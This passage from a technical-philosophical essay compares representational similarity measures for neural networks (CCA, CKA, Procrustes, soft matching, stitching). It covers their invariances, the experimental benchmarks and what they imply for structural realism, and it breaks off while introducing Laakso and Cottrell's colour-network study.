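Raghu and colleagues describe a neuron by the list of its responses to a dataset. With *n* inputs, each neuron is a point in *n*-dimensional space. A layer is the subspace its neurons span, which is the set of all response patterns that weighted sums of those neurons can produce. SVCCA keeps enough of a layer's main directions of variation to account for 99% of its variance, then applies CCA to those directions.

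Their experiments suggested that the useful directions are spread across several neurons. They trained networks to sort the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. In a layer of 512 neurons, keeping only the top 25 directions that SVCCA found gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping all 512. When they projected the top 20 directions onto the 100 neurons most important to them, accuracy fell, which suggests that each direction involves at least five neurons on average.

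According to Kornblith and colleagues, Raghu and colleagues argued that linear invariance is right because the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear transformation. If *X* is a layer's table of activations, the next layer computes σ(*XW* + *β*), where *W* contains its weights, *β* contains constants and σ is a nonlinear function. Replacing *X* with *XA* and *W* with *A*⁻¹*W*, for any invertible matrix *A*, leaves *XW* unchanged. For the tall rectangle, dividing the next layer's weights on the vertical neuron by three cancels the stretch.

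### Three objections

Kornblith and colleagues' first objection is the collapse we have already seen, which occurs when a table's rows are linearly independent and so requires at least as many neurons as inputs. They prove it for every similarity index *s* with linear invariance, meaning that *s*(*X*, *Z*) = *s*(*XA*, *Z*) for every invertible *A*. If *X* and *Y* each have *n* linearly independent rows and *p* columns, then *s*(*X*, *Z*) = *s*(*Y*, *Z*) for any third table *Z*.

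To prove this, we add *p* − *n* further rows to *X*, perpendicular to the existing ones and independent of each other. This gives a square, invertible table *X*⁺. We do the same to *Y* to get *Y*⁺, and let *A* be (*X*⁺)⁻¹*Y*⁺. Then *X*⁺*A* = *Y*⁺, and the first *n* rows of this equation are *XA* = *Y*. The index therefore can't distinguish *X* from *Y*, even if *X* comes from a trained network and *Y* is random noise. Some convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, have more neurons in a layer than images in their training set, so comparing two of them with such an index would take more images than training them did.

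The second objection is that training is sensitive to stretching. Let *w* be the weights that one neuron in the next layer gives to the activations, and let *g* be the gradient of the error with respect to *w*. Gradient descent with step size *η* changes *w* by −*ηg*. Now transform the activations by *A* and start from the weights *w*′ = *A*⁻¹*w*, which give the same output. The gradient with respect to *w*′ is *A*ᵀ*g*, so the step changes *w*′ by −*ηA*ᵀ*g*. In terms of the original weights, *w* = *Aw*′, this is a change of

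−*ηAA*ᵀ*g*

which equals the original step for every gradient only if *AA*ᵀ is the identity, that is, if *A* is orthogonal. For the tall rectangle, *AA*ᵀ has the diagonal entries 1 and 9, so training adjusts the network's use of the vertical neuron nine times as fast. If training stops early, or if many settings of the weights fit the data, this affects the function that the network ends up computing.

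Rotations have no such effect if the distribution of initial weights is rotationally symmetric, as it is when the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. Rotating these weights gives an equally likely set, so Kornblith and colleagues conclude that training on rotated activations leads to the same distribution of outcomes.

Their third objection is that the amount of variation in each direction is similar from one training run to the next. For two networks with different initial weights, they plotted the CIFAR-10 test images along the first two principal components of an intermediate layer, the directions in which its activations vary most. The two plots look alike. Large principal components largely determine the Euclidean distances between images, so those distances are similar across networks too. An index with linear invariance would give two networks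 that match only in their largest components the same score as two that match only in their smallest.

However, recurring large components may reflect only part of what networks learn. *Representation biases* (2025) argues that representations favour features that are easier to learn, and that two systems can therefore appear highly similar when they share only some features.

### The layer-matching experiment

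Kornblith and colleagues tested the indexes on ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer architecture and different initial weights. For each layer in one network, they found the most similar layer in each of the others and checked whether it was the corresponding layer. They left out the final layer, so a random guess among the other nine would be right about 11% of the time.

| Index | Correct matches |
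|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared | 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to correlations that account for more of a layer's activity | 11.1% |
| Linear regression of one layer on the other | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC, which is linear CKA without the normalisation | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Gaussian CKA, bandwidth 0.2 of the median distance | 80.6% |
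| Gaussian CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1% |
| Gaussian CKA, bandwidth 0.8 | 99.3% |

Linear CKA did far better than the CCA indexes, but the invariance group does not explain all the differences in accuracy. Linear HSIC ignores rotations just as linear CKA does, yet it found only 22% of the matches because it is sensitive to the overall size of the activations. The three versions of Gaussian CKA share an invariance group, but their accuracy ranges from 81% to 99%.

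The number of inputs, in this case the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, also affected the results. If each position in an image counts as a separate neuron, the widest layers have 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 neurons, which is too few for the theorem to apply. But width still affects CCA scores to a lesser degree. If two layers contain only random noise, their expected mean squared canonical correlation is the width of the wider layer divided by the number of inputs. This is about 0.33 for the widest layers and about 0.001 for two layers of 64 neurons. CCA therefore tends to give wide layers higher scores, which may help to explain why mean CCA did worse than guessing.

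Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They trained ten Transformer encoders for translation, each with 12 sublayers of equal width, and compared them on 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words). They took activations at four places in each sublayer. Depending on the place, mean CCA found between 85% and 95% of the matches, and linear CKA found between 74% and 96%. CCA found more than CKA at three of the four places. A measure that ignores uneven stretches could therefore match layers well when the layers had equal widths and the inputs were plentiful.

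At the fourth place, however, the stretches did contain useful information. Each sublayer includes a step that multiplies each neuron's activations by a factor learned for that neuron. Mean CCA is invariant to this rescaling, so its accuracy was 85.3% both before and after the step, whereas linear CKA's rose from 78.6% to 95.6%.

### Function and training as grounds for a choice

The theorem is about how many inputs a comparison needs. Given enough inputs, two networks' representations can span different subspaces, and a linearly invariant index can detect the difference. Someone who believes in linear structure can therefore accept the theorem and ask for more inputs. Linear CKA is also biased when inputs are few, so small samples are a problem for both sides.

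The training argument holds for any number of inputs, but it relies on a different kind of fact. Raghu and colleagues' position concerns what a trained network now computes, while Kornblith and colleagues' concerns how it came to compute it. The stretch and the compensating change in the next layer make no difference when the network is only run with its weights frozen, but the stretch can lead to a different network if training continues. For a realist who takes structure to include what would happen under other circumstances, the dispute is about whether further training is one of those circumstances.

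The training argument also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, a widely used alternative, scales each weight's update according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. Rotating the activations mixes the gradients of different weights, which changes these scales. In general, training with Adam follows an equivalent course only under permutations and changes of sign. For a network trained with Adam, the same argument therefore gives a reason to count most rotations as differences.

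### What ReLU layers allow

Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear transformations are compatible with such a function. For a nonlinear function σ, they look for every invertible *A* that has an invertible partner *B* with

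σ(*Ax*) = *Bσ*(*x*) for every *x*

One can then build *A* into the layer's own weights and *B*⁻¹ into the next layer's without changing the function the network computes. If σ is the identity, every invertible *A* qualifies. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, only permutations of the neurons do. For ReLU, *A* can permute the neurons and multiply each by its own positive number.

An example shows why rotations fail. ReLU turns both (1, −1) and (1, −2) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the two points by 45° anticlockwise, they move to about (1.41, 0) and (2.12, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (1.41, 0) and (2.12, 0). No *B* can produce this result, because it would have to send (1, 0) to two different points.

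The next-layer argument avoids this difficulty by transforming the activations after the ReLU. But a ReLU layer may be unable to produce the resulting table. For example, rotating the wide rectangle by 45° moves C from (0, 1) to (−0.71, 0.71), and a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

So if the transformed network must keep its architecture and its function, neither side of the 2019 dispute picks the right group of transformations to ignore for ReLU layers. Linear invariance ignores too many. Orthogonal invariance ignores rotations that the architecture does not allow, and it treats representations as different when they differ only by rescalings of single neurons, which the architecture does allow. The wide and tall rectangles have the same structure by the ReLU standard, although their linear CKA is 0.62. Ignoring rescalings as well as rotations would not help, because Kornblith and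 colleagues point out that any invertible linear transformation can be built from rotations, reflections and a rescaling of the axes. Ignoring all of these is the same as linear invariance.

Godfrey and colleagues tested this on small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They transformed one layer's weights, froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell much less after a random permutation and rescaling than after a random rotation.

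They also joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with different initial weights, through a connecting map they trained. When the map could be any linear transformation plus a constant, the joined network was almost as accurate as the originals, at about 91%. When the map could only permute and rescale neurons, accuracy stayed within ten percentage points of the originals at all but one layer. Much of the difference between the two networks thus lay in the order and scale of their neurons, but connecting them accurately still required mixing neurons.

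Godfrey and colleagues note that weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, makes some rescalings in the ReLU group more likely than others. Also, if the architecture adds one layer's activations to a later layer's, both layers need the same permutation and rescaling.

### Agreement between single neurons

If an architecture singles out the neuron axes, separately trained networks might develop similar neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such axes a privileged basis, but notes that features often don't align with them. Measuring how well neurons agree across networks requires a similarity index that is unaffected by their order but sensitive to rotation.

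Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, proposed one that also works for layers of different sizes. Each of the *p* neurons in the first layer has a weight of 1/*p* to distribute among the neurons of the second, and each of the *q* neurons in the second must receive a total of 1/*q*. If *P*ᵢⱼ is the weight that neuron *i* gives to neuron *j*, and *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between their responses, the soft matching correlation is the largest possible value of

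Σᵢⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ*r*ᵢⱼ

For layers of equal size, the soft matching score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing of neurons. An easier method matches each neuron to its most similar counterpart and allows repeats, but then a layer with very many neurons resembles almost any other layer. Khosla and Williams give an example in which two uncorrelated layers each match a larger third layer perfectly by this method, while soft matching gives 0.5.

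We can compare the wide rectangle with two altered versions of itself. Soft matching correlation and linear CKA are each sensitive to only one of the two changes, and CCA is sensitive to neither.

| Change to the wide rectangle | Mean CCA | Linear CKA | Soft matching correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple the vertical neuron's activations | 1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Rotate by 45° | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

To find out whether real networks share axes, Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one network's activations towards a random orientation and recomputed the score against another network. The score fell steadily in both early and late layers of image classifiers, whereas rotation should make no systematic difference if the original axes were arbitrary. This happened for networks that differed only in their initial weights, for two different architectures, and for networks trained on different datasets.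 *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) later reported consistent axes across people's brains, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input.

Some evidence suggests that ReLUs help make the axes special. Godfrey and colleagues counted how many neurons in an image classifier responded to recognisable concepts, and found fewer as they rotated the activations. The number did not fall with rotation in a version of the network without a ReLU at the layer's output.

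Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether the shared axes improve performance. They trained 180 image classifiers while pushing one layer's soft matching score with a reference network either up or down. At every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference classified images more accurately than those pushed away from it. But soft matching also depends on the overall geometry, so lowering the score may have pushed the networks away from a useful geometry, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of the axes.

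Axes that recur across networks need not be single neurons. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) broke down the similarities between objects in 162 vision models into a small set of dimensions on which no object has a negative value. Some dimensions recurred across many models, and these were easier to interpret than the model-specific ones. Most rotations would introduce negative values, so ruling those out can pick out axes even from a table of similarities that contains no information about individual neurons. Pairwise similarities can therefore sometimes reveal axes that networks share.

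Language models are a harder test because researchers often study their residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and no ReLU or similar function acts on its neurons separately. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model, Pythia-160M, with 11 other language models and with a copy trained from a different random seed. The study matched each neuron in one model to the most correlated neuron in the other, then measured the correlation on sentences not used for matching. The average was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the original axes did better in all 12 pairs. Several neurons can have the same match, but the comparison is fair because rotation doesn't change a layer's width.

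The small gap means that most of the agreement doesn't depend on the original axes. De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that best aligns the neurons, and the one they found aligned them much better than the original axes did. They call the axes partially canonical. Rotation-invariant measures miss a consistent but small part of what these models share. In image classifiers, the original axes come much closer to the best alignment.

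In pairs of Pythia models that differed in their random seeds, the gap grew from an average of 0.003 before training, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, to 0.014 at the end. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) attributes privileged axes to the constraints of the task, but de Varda and colleagues point out that the theory's result for single neurons requires a nonlinear function acting on each neuron separately. They suggest, but have not tested, that Adam may be a cause in the residual stream, since it scales the updates to each weight separately, including the weights through which layers write to the stream. If they are right, the way these models are trained is a reason to count rotations as differences, whereas Kornblith and colleagues concluded the opposite for plain gradient descent.

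## Testing measures by what networks do

The arguments so far about which transformations to ignore have come from how networks are built and trained. Another approach is to prefer measures whose scores change when networks behave differently and stay the same when they don't. We could also use this approach to choose between linear CKA and Procrustes distance, which often rank networks differently. Arguments about invariance groups can't settle that choice, because both measures are functions of the centred Gram matrix.

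### One structure, two rankings

Suppose a layer has ten uncorrelated neurons. The first has a variance of 9 and the other nine have a variance of 1 each, so the first accounts for half of the total variance. We make two altered copies of the layer and compare each with the original.

| Altered copy | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The nine weaker neurons silenced | 0.95 | 0.71 |
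| The strongest neuron's activations halved | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The first copy is closer to the original according to CKA, but the second is closer according to Procrustes similarity. As with the two rectangles, CKA multiplies variances, whereas Procrustes similarity multiplies standard deviations. When the original is compared with itself, the strongest neuron contributes 9 × 9 = 81 to CKA's sum and the other nine together contribute 9, while the two contributions to Procrustes similarity are equal. CKA therefore depends mostly on the directions in which a layer varies most.

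Harvey and colleagues found that CKA and Procrustes scores can differ two- or threefold for randomly generated pairs of Gram matrices. They trace the difference to how distance between the matrices is measured, since CKA corresponds to straight-line distance and Procrustes to the Bures distance. A straight line extended beyond two Gram matrices can reach a matrix that no representation could produce, because some weighted sum of conditions would have a negative squared length. Paths based on the Bures distance avoid this, but Harvey and colleagues don't conclude that the Bures distance is better in general.

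They also note that if a sequence of Gram matrices converges to a limit under one distance, it converges to the same limit under the other. This agreement is enough for Worrall's claim that old equations survive as limiting cases. Ranking networks by similarity also requires a scale for structures that match only in part.

### The triangle inequality

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* recommends measures that satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. If two networks are both close to a third, they must be fairly close to each other. Many methods for clustering networks rely on this property, and it also helps in finding an average network that lies as near as possible to all members of a group.

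Subtracting a similarity score from 1 does not always give such a distance. For example, suppose three layers respond to the same four conditions. In layer B the conditions form a square, in layer A only the horizontal neuron is active, and in layer C only the vertical one is. Linear CKA is 0.71 between A and B, 0.71 between B and C, and 0 between A and C. Subtracting from 1 gives distances of 0.29, 0.29 and 1, so the distance from A to C is greater than the sum of the other two. Procrustes similarity gives the same values here, so it has the same problem.

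Procrustes distance itself does satisfy the inequality, as the paper's *Supplementary Information* proves. Let *Q*₁ be the rotation that best aligns B with A, and *Q*₂ the one that best aligns C with B. Applying *Q*₂ and then *Q*₁ to C is one way to align it with A, though perhaps not the best. Hence

*d*(A, C) ≤ ‖A − C*Q*₂*Q*₁‖ ≤ ‖A − B*Q*₁‖ + ‖B*Q*₁ − C*Q*₂*Q*₁‖

The last term equals ‖B − C*Q*₂‖, because applying *Q*₁ to both tables doesn't change the distance between them. The right-hand side is therefore *d*(A, B) + *d*(B, C).

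Violations occur in real data. The study compared 48 regions of the mouse brain, recorded while the animals watched a film. Of the 1,128 pairs of regions, 17 violated the inequality when the distance was 1 minus Procrustes similarity, and 14 did with rank-based RSA. About 10% of pairs of image classifiers from a large public collection also violated it.

This is a good reason to use a proper distance, but it is little evidence about which structure is real. The proof requires only a group of transformations that preserve distances, so it also works for permutations of the neurons, and for invertible linear transformations if the tables are whitened first. It doesn't favour Procrustes over CKA either, because the angle whose cosine is the CKA score also satisfies the inequality. In the example, the angles are 45°, 45° and 90°. Converting scores to angles never changes which of two pairs of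 networks is more similar, so a measure can be made to satisfy the inequality without changing how it ranks them.

Results obtained with a distance are better evidence. The same study placed 2,000 image classifiers on a map that approximately preserved the Procrustes-type distances between them. A network's position predicted its test accuracy moderately well, even when the map used only the first layer, which had the same architecture in every network. According to the paper, though, geometry may be only loosely tied to the algorithm a network uses.

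### Seeds, depth and deleted components

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested measures directly against behaviour in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They began by assuming that a measure should give a small distance between corresponding layers of networks that differ only in their random seed, and a large distance between a layer and a copy that has lost information the network needs.

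The first test used pairs of BERT models, an early family of Transformer language models. By projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did better, distinguishing the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same network. Procrustes distance could do so only for layers four or five apart.

For the second test, they deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest. After each deletion they trained a probe, a linear classifier on the layer's activations, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They also measured how much they could delete before the distance from the intact layer exceeded the usual distance between two seeds. The probe was 80% accurate before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing.

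| Measure | Share of components deleted at that point | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA failed this test for the same reason that it gave 0.95 to our layer with nine silenced neurons.

Ding and colleagues quantified the tests by taking the best-performing network or layer in a collection as a reference. They then correlated the other members' distances from the reference with how much less accurate they were. The table gives Spearman's rank correlations for five of their comparisons of language models. In the last three rows, the networks had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another and were tested on an unfamiliar kind of sentence.

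| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | Linear CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer depth | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe: sentiment of film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Seed for the final stage of training | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds for both stages of training | Sentence pairs involving antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
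| Seeds for both stages of training | Sentence pairs involving numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance came first once and second in the other four rows. It had the highest average over all the language tests, but only just, at 0.58 against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for projection-weighted CCA. A different mixture of tests could have put another measure first, because varying the depth favours CKA, while deleting small components favours measures that give them more weight.

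The most interesting result is in the third row. The networks' accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, although they did about equally well on ordinary sentences. Distances measured on ordinary sentences alone partly predicted which networks would fail on the misleading ones. The differences between seeds, which the first test had treated as noise, mattered to behaviour here. In the last row, however, no measure did much better than chance.

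### Changing the score and keeping the behaviour

A measure can also fail in the other direction, by changing a great deal when behaviour hardly changes. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens to linear CKA when one takes a layer, moves some of its conditions a distance *c* in a single direction, and compares the result with the original. Let *S* be the smaller of the moved and unmoved groups, and ρ its share of the conditions. They proved that as *c* grows, CKA approaches

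(ρ / (1 − ρ)) · (‖mean of *S*‖² / mean of ‖*x*‖²) · √*D*

where *x* ranges over the centred conditions and *D* is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the layer varies in. After a large move, the contrast between moved and unmoved conditions dominates the new Gram matrix. CKA then depends only on how strong that one contrast was in the original layer.

Suppose we move one image out of 10,000, its activations have typical length, and *D* is 100. CKA's limit is then about 0.001, although 9,999 images have not moved. By the same reasoning, the limit for Procrustes similarity is √(ρ/(1 − ρ)) times the length of *S*'s mean over the root-mean-square length of the conditions, which is 0.01 here. Mean CCA hardly changes, because weighted sums of neurons that ignore the direction of movement are the same as before. With *p* neurons, it stays at or above (*p* − 1)/*p*. Nearest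 neighbours also stay the same for almost every image. CKA and Procrustes are therefore both sensitive to a single large direction, whereas Ding and colleagues' deletion test showed that CKA neglects small ones.

Davari and colleagues applied such moves to the last hidden layer of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, shifting the representations of one class without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted representations fell to nearly zero, but the same linear classifier could still sort both with over 90% accuracy.

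They also retrained a network to have CKA scores they chose while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. The original network's accuracy was 85.9%. Accuracy was 85.5% when they made all the layers as similar as possible, and 85.4% when they made them as dissimilar as possible. They could also make the grid of scores between layers resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracy falling by less than one percentage point. In the network with maximally similar layers, they found that training had moved some images of a single class far away from the rest, much as in the theorem.

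Davari and colleagues say that they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA in general, and that such transformations may never arise in many applications. But unusual inputs do sometimes dominate real comparisons. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that attributed a pattern of high CKA scores in large networks to a few data points.

The low scores in these experiments are accurate, since the distances between conditions did change. But the experiments undermine the inference from a change in distances to a change in function. If a representation moves in a direction perpendicular to the next layer's weights, the output does not change. Someone who identifies structure with what affects the network's output would have to ignore such moves. But the directions that can be ignored depend on the weights of each network's next layer, so no single invariance group describes them for all networks.

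### A benchmark with no overall winner

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, ran a much wider comparison, with 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets. The networks processed images, text or graphs, such as networks of papers that cite each other. Two of the six tests resemble Ding and colleagues' approach, and ask whether similarity scores predict differences in accuracy or in individual outputs. The other four use networks or layers that ought to differ in a known way:

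- Some networks learned from correct labels and others from partly or wholly random ones.
- Some training data contained a shortcut, an artificial feature that gave away the label, and the shortcut was more reliable for some networks than for others.
- Some networks trained on altered copies of the inputs, which teaches them to ignore the alterations.
- Layers further apart in one network should be less similar than layers close together.

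The results for BERT on film reviews show how the ranking changes. Jaccard similarity is similar to mutual nearest neighbours, but it divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two sets combined. The Procrustes score ignores isotropic scaling. The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. The other rows show how well the scores separate the groups of networks, with 1 for perfect separation.

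| Test | Projection-weighted CCA | Procrustes | Linear CKA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in accuracy | −0.33 | −0.14 | −0.06 | 0.17 |
| Differences in outputs | −0.32 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Random labels | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Shortcuts | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Altered inputs | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Distance between layers | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

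Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity ranked first for images. Procrustes always ranked in the top half, which fits its consistent second place in Ding and colleagues' tests.

The benchmark also gives mixed evidence on whether isotropic scaling should count as a difference. It tests Procrustes distance with and without a step that gives every table the same overall size. The overall size of the activations was informative for BERT, where omitting the step raised the separation of networks trained on correct and random labels from 0.49 to 0.86. It was misleading for a graph network, where omitting the step lowered the correlation with differences in outputs from 0.63 to −0.18.

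Klabunde and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the lack of a general ground truth for similarity. Networks can differ in accuracy, in the features they rely on or in their training data, and one measure may not reflect all of these differences. Their tests used only the last hidden layer, except when comparing layers with each other, so the rankings may not hold for earlier layers.

### Similarity as shared decodable information

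The benchmarks show which measures predict behaviour, but not why. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, offer an explanation for several measures. Suppose something downstream of a layer uses a weighted sum of the neurons to read off a target, which assigns a number to each condition, with a penalty on large weights, large outputs, or both. We can find the best readout of the same target from each of two layers and take the inner product of their outputs. Averaging over many targets and normalising gives linear CKA if only large weights are penalised, and the mean squared canonical correlation if only large outputs are.

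We can check this on the wide and tall rectangles. One target is −1 for the conditions on the left and 1 for those on the right, and another is −1 for the bottom and 1 for the top. If large weights are penalized, a readout recovers a target more strongly when the layer varies more in the direction along which that target changes.

| Target | Wide, costly weights | Tall, costly weights | Either, costly output |
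|---|---|---|---|
| Left against right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom against top | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1 |

The cosine between (1, 0.25) and (1, 2.25) is 0.62, which is the linear CKA we found before. When only the output is penalized, both layers give (1, 1) and the score is 1, as with CCA. So the old dispute over uneven stretches depends on whether the reader is penalized for large weights. Without that penalty, a stretch makes no difference to what the reader can read, but with it, a weakly varying direction is harder to use.

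This result depends on which targets we average over. Harvey and colleagues assume that the values a target gives to different conditions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Under this assumption, two nearly identical photographs of a dog are no more likely to have similar targets than a photograph of a dog and one of a lorry, unlike in most real tasks. For the rectangles, either target alone gives a score of 1, because the two readouts are proportional. The score falls to 0.62 only when we average over both. Other distributions of tasks would generally give different scores, and their formula allows for such distributions.

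If the Procrustes distance between two suitably normalised layers is small, their readouts must be close on average, though the distance is not itself an average of this kind. The converse can fail when the two Gram matrices differ a little in many directions. If the difference is spread evenly over 50 directions, the average decoding distance can't exceed 0.28, while the Procrustes distance can be as large as √2, its maximum. Procrustes distance is therefore the stricter standard, since two layers can fail it and still support much the same linear readouts.

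### Stitching and usable information

Model stitching connects networks through a trained map, called the stitcher, instead of reading targets from two layers. Godfrey and colleagues used this method with their ReLU networks. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, relate stitching to the geometric measures.

They start from the idea that information is worth only what a given kind of predictor can do with it. Let 𝒱 be a family of predictors, such as all linear ones. The usable information that a representation *Z* carries about a task *Y* is

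*I*𝒱(*Z* → *Y*) = *H*𝒱(*Y*) − *H*𝒱(*Y* | *Z*)

where *H*𝒱(*Y* | *Z*) is the lowest average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, that any member of 𝒱 can reach using *Z*, and *H*𝒱(*Y*) is the lowest it can reach without *Z*. Suppose the task is to say which diagonal of the wide rectangle a condition lies on. No linear predictor does better than guessing, so the usable information is zero. A predictor that multiplies the two centred activations is always right, so for a family that contains it the usable information is one full bit.

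Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither adds usable information to the other. Almudévar and Ortega prove that the extra error after stitching measures how far two layers fall short of this in one direction, so testing for similarity requires stitching both ways. A layer can always replace the next one, because the network's own computation between them can serve as the stitcher, but the later layer may have discarded information that the earlier one had.

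Representational similarity is then functional similarity on the most demanding task, reconstructing the input. So it guarantees functional similarity on every task whose answer the input determines, provided the stitchers are flexible enough to combine. Functional similarity on one task doesn't guarantee representational similarity, because two networks can both keep everything the task needs and discard different irrelevant details.

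Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. When a map from the chosen family could reconstruct one layer from another almost perfectly, stitching nearly always kept over 95% of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low representational similarity also kept that much. Pairs generally scored higher on sorting images into 20 broad classes than into the 100 narrower ones the networks had learned. Among the simpler, fully connected networks, CKA scores closely followed how well a rotation and a rescaling could reconstruct one layer from another, with an *R*² of 0.94. Almudévar and Ortega tested only vision networks and never stitched between different types of architecture.

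The framework doesn't determine which structure to believe in, because enlarging the family of maps never lowers similarity. If the family includes every map, any two layers that keep all inputs distinct contain the same information, so Newman's result applies again. Almudévar and Ortega accept that there is no universal measure, and they see researchers as free to choose the family that fits what they mean by "similar".

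### Is this still realism?

A critic may reply that allowing this freedom amounts to instrumentalism, the view that scientific theories are tools for making predictions and need not describe anything beyond what we observe. If we call a structure privileged because it predicts the behaviour we care about, then "privileged" seems to mean only "useful for this purpose". A structural realist is supposed to describe what networks are like, regardless of what we want to predict.

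The realist can answer that explaining behaviour is the ordinary way to get evidence for a structure. Fresnel's equations were accepted because they correctly predicted how much light is reflected, and nobody thinks they describe only our interest in reflections. A realist's best evidence is usually a theory's success on something that played no part in choosing it. Ding and colleagues' result on misleading sentences is partly of this kind, since the distances between responses to ordinary sentences predicted failures on the misleading ones, though the success was modest, with a rank correlation of about 0.55.

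This reply works against the general charge, but it is harder to defend when different measures best track different behaviours. Part of the disagreement is harmless, since CKA and Procrustes only weight the same Gram matrix differently. That matrix also determines which conditions are neighbours and how large the activations are. If differences in outputs correlate with changes in neighbours, and the effects of random labels correlate with changes in activation size, both may depend on parts of a single structure, which would explain why no one measure tracks every behaviour best.

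However, this defence makes the structure richer than behaviour requires. Worrall could give up the ether because Fresnel's predictions needed only the equations. Davari and colleagues changed distances drastically without affecting what the network does, so by the same standard a realist should give up those distances. If a realist keeps only what a behaviour needs, the remaining structure will differ for each behaviour, and possibly for each network. A realist can believe in all of these structures, but then has no single privileged one.

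A measure can predict a network's behaviour without explaining it. Deeper layers of BERT differ more from early ones and also support better probes, so a measure can predict probe accuracy just by tracking depth. Only an intervention could show that the behaviour depends on the structure being measured.

A measure's success on new cases is a fairer test of realism about it than whether behaviour helped to select it. Procrustes distance did well in Ding and colleagues' tests and stayed in the top half on a benchmark with many more tasks and architectures. This is some evidence that it captures more than the peculiarities of one test. CKA ranked first on language but eleventh on graphs, which is evidence against treating its particular weighting as a fact about networks in general.

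## Comparing networks with brains by their pairwise distances

Neuroscientists often use RSA to ask whether an artificial network processes images as a brain does. They compare the distances between the network's responses to a set of pictures with the distances between a brain's responses to the same pictures. Philosophers disagree about what the two systems have in common when these distances match. It could be the meanings of their internal states, the mechanism by which they recognise objects, or only a resemblance between two tables of numbers. The argument began before neuroscientists adopted RSA, in a dispute about whether two neural networks could share meanings.

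### Networks that encode colours differently

Paul Churchland proposed in 1989 that two states of a network are alike in meaning to the extent that they lie close together in its activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that closeness makes sense only within a single space. To say that your concept of a dog is close to mine, we would have to place both in the same space, and the dimensions of your space would have to mean the same as mine, which brings back the question of shared meaning. The difficulty is concrete for networks, since two of them may have different numbers of neurons and different weights.

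Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, agreed that a state's meaning depends on its relations to other states, but argued that we can compare these relations across networks. They correlated the Euclidean distances between one network's representations of the inputs with the corresponding distances in the other network. Neuroscientists named this method RSA ten years later. The networks can differ in size because the calculation doesn't match individual neurons. In a longer paper in 2000, Laakso and Cottrell compared the rank order of the distances instead.

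Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a set of light intensities at different wavelengths. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they likened to the sensory systems of different species.

| Encoding | What the network receives |
|---|---|
| Real | 12 intensities, as numbers from 0 to 1 |
| Binary | The same intensities as eight-digit binary numbers |
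| Gaussian | Each intensity as a bump of activity across five input units |
| Sequential | The three digits of the sample's position in the dataset, which was sorted by colour |

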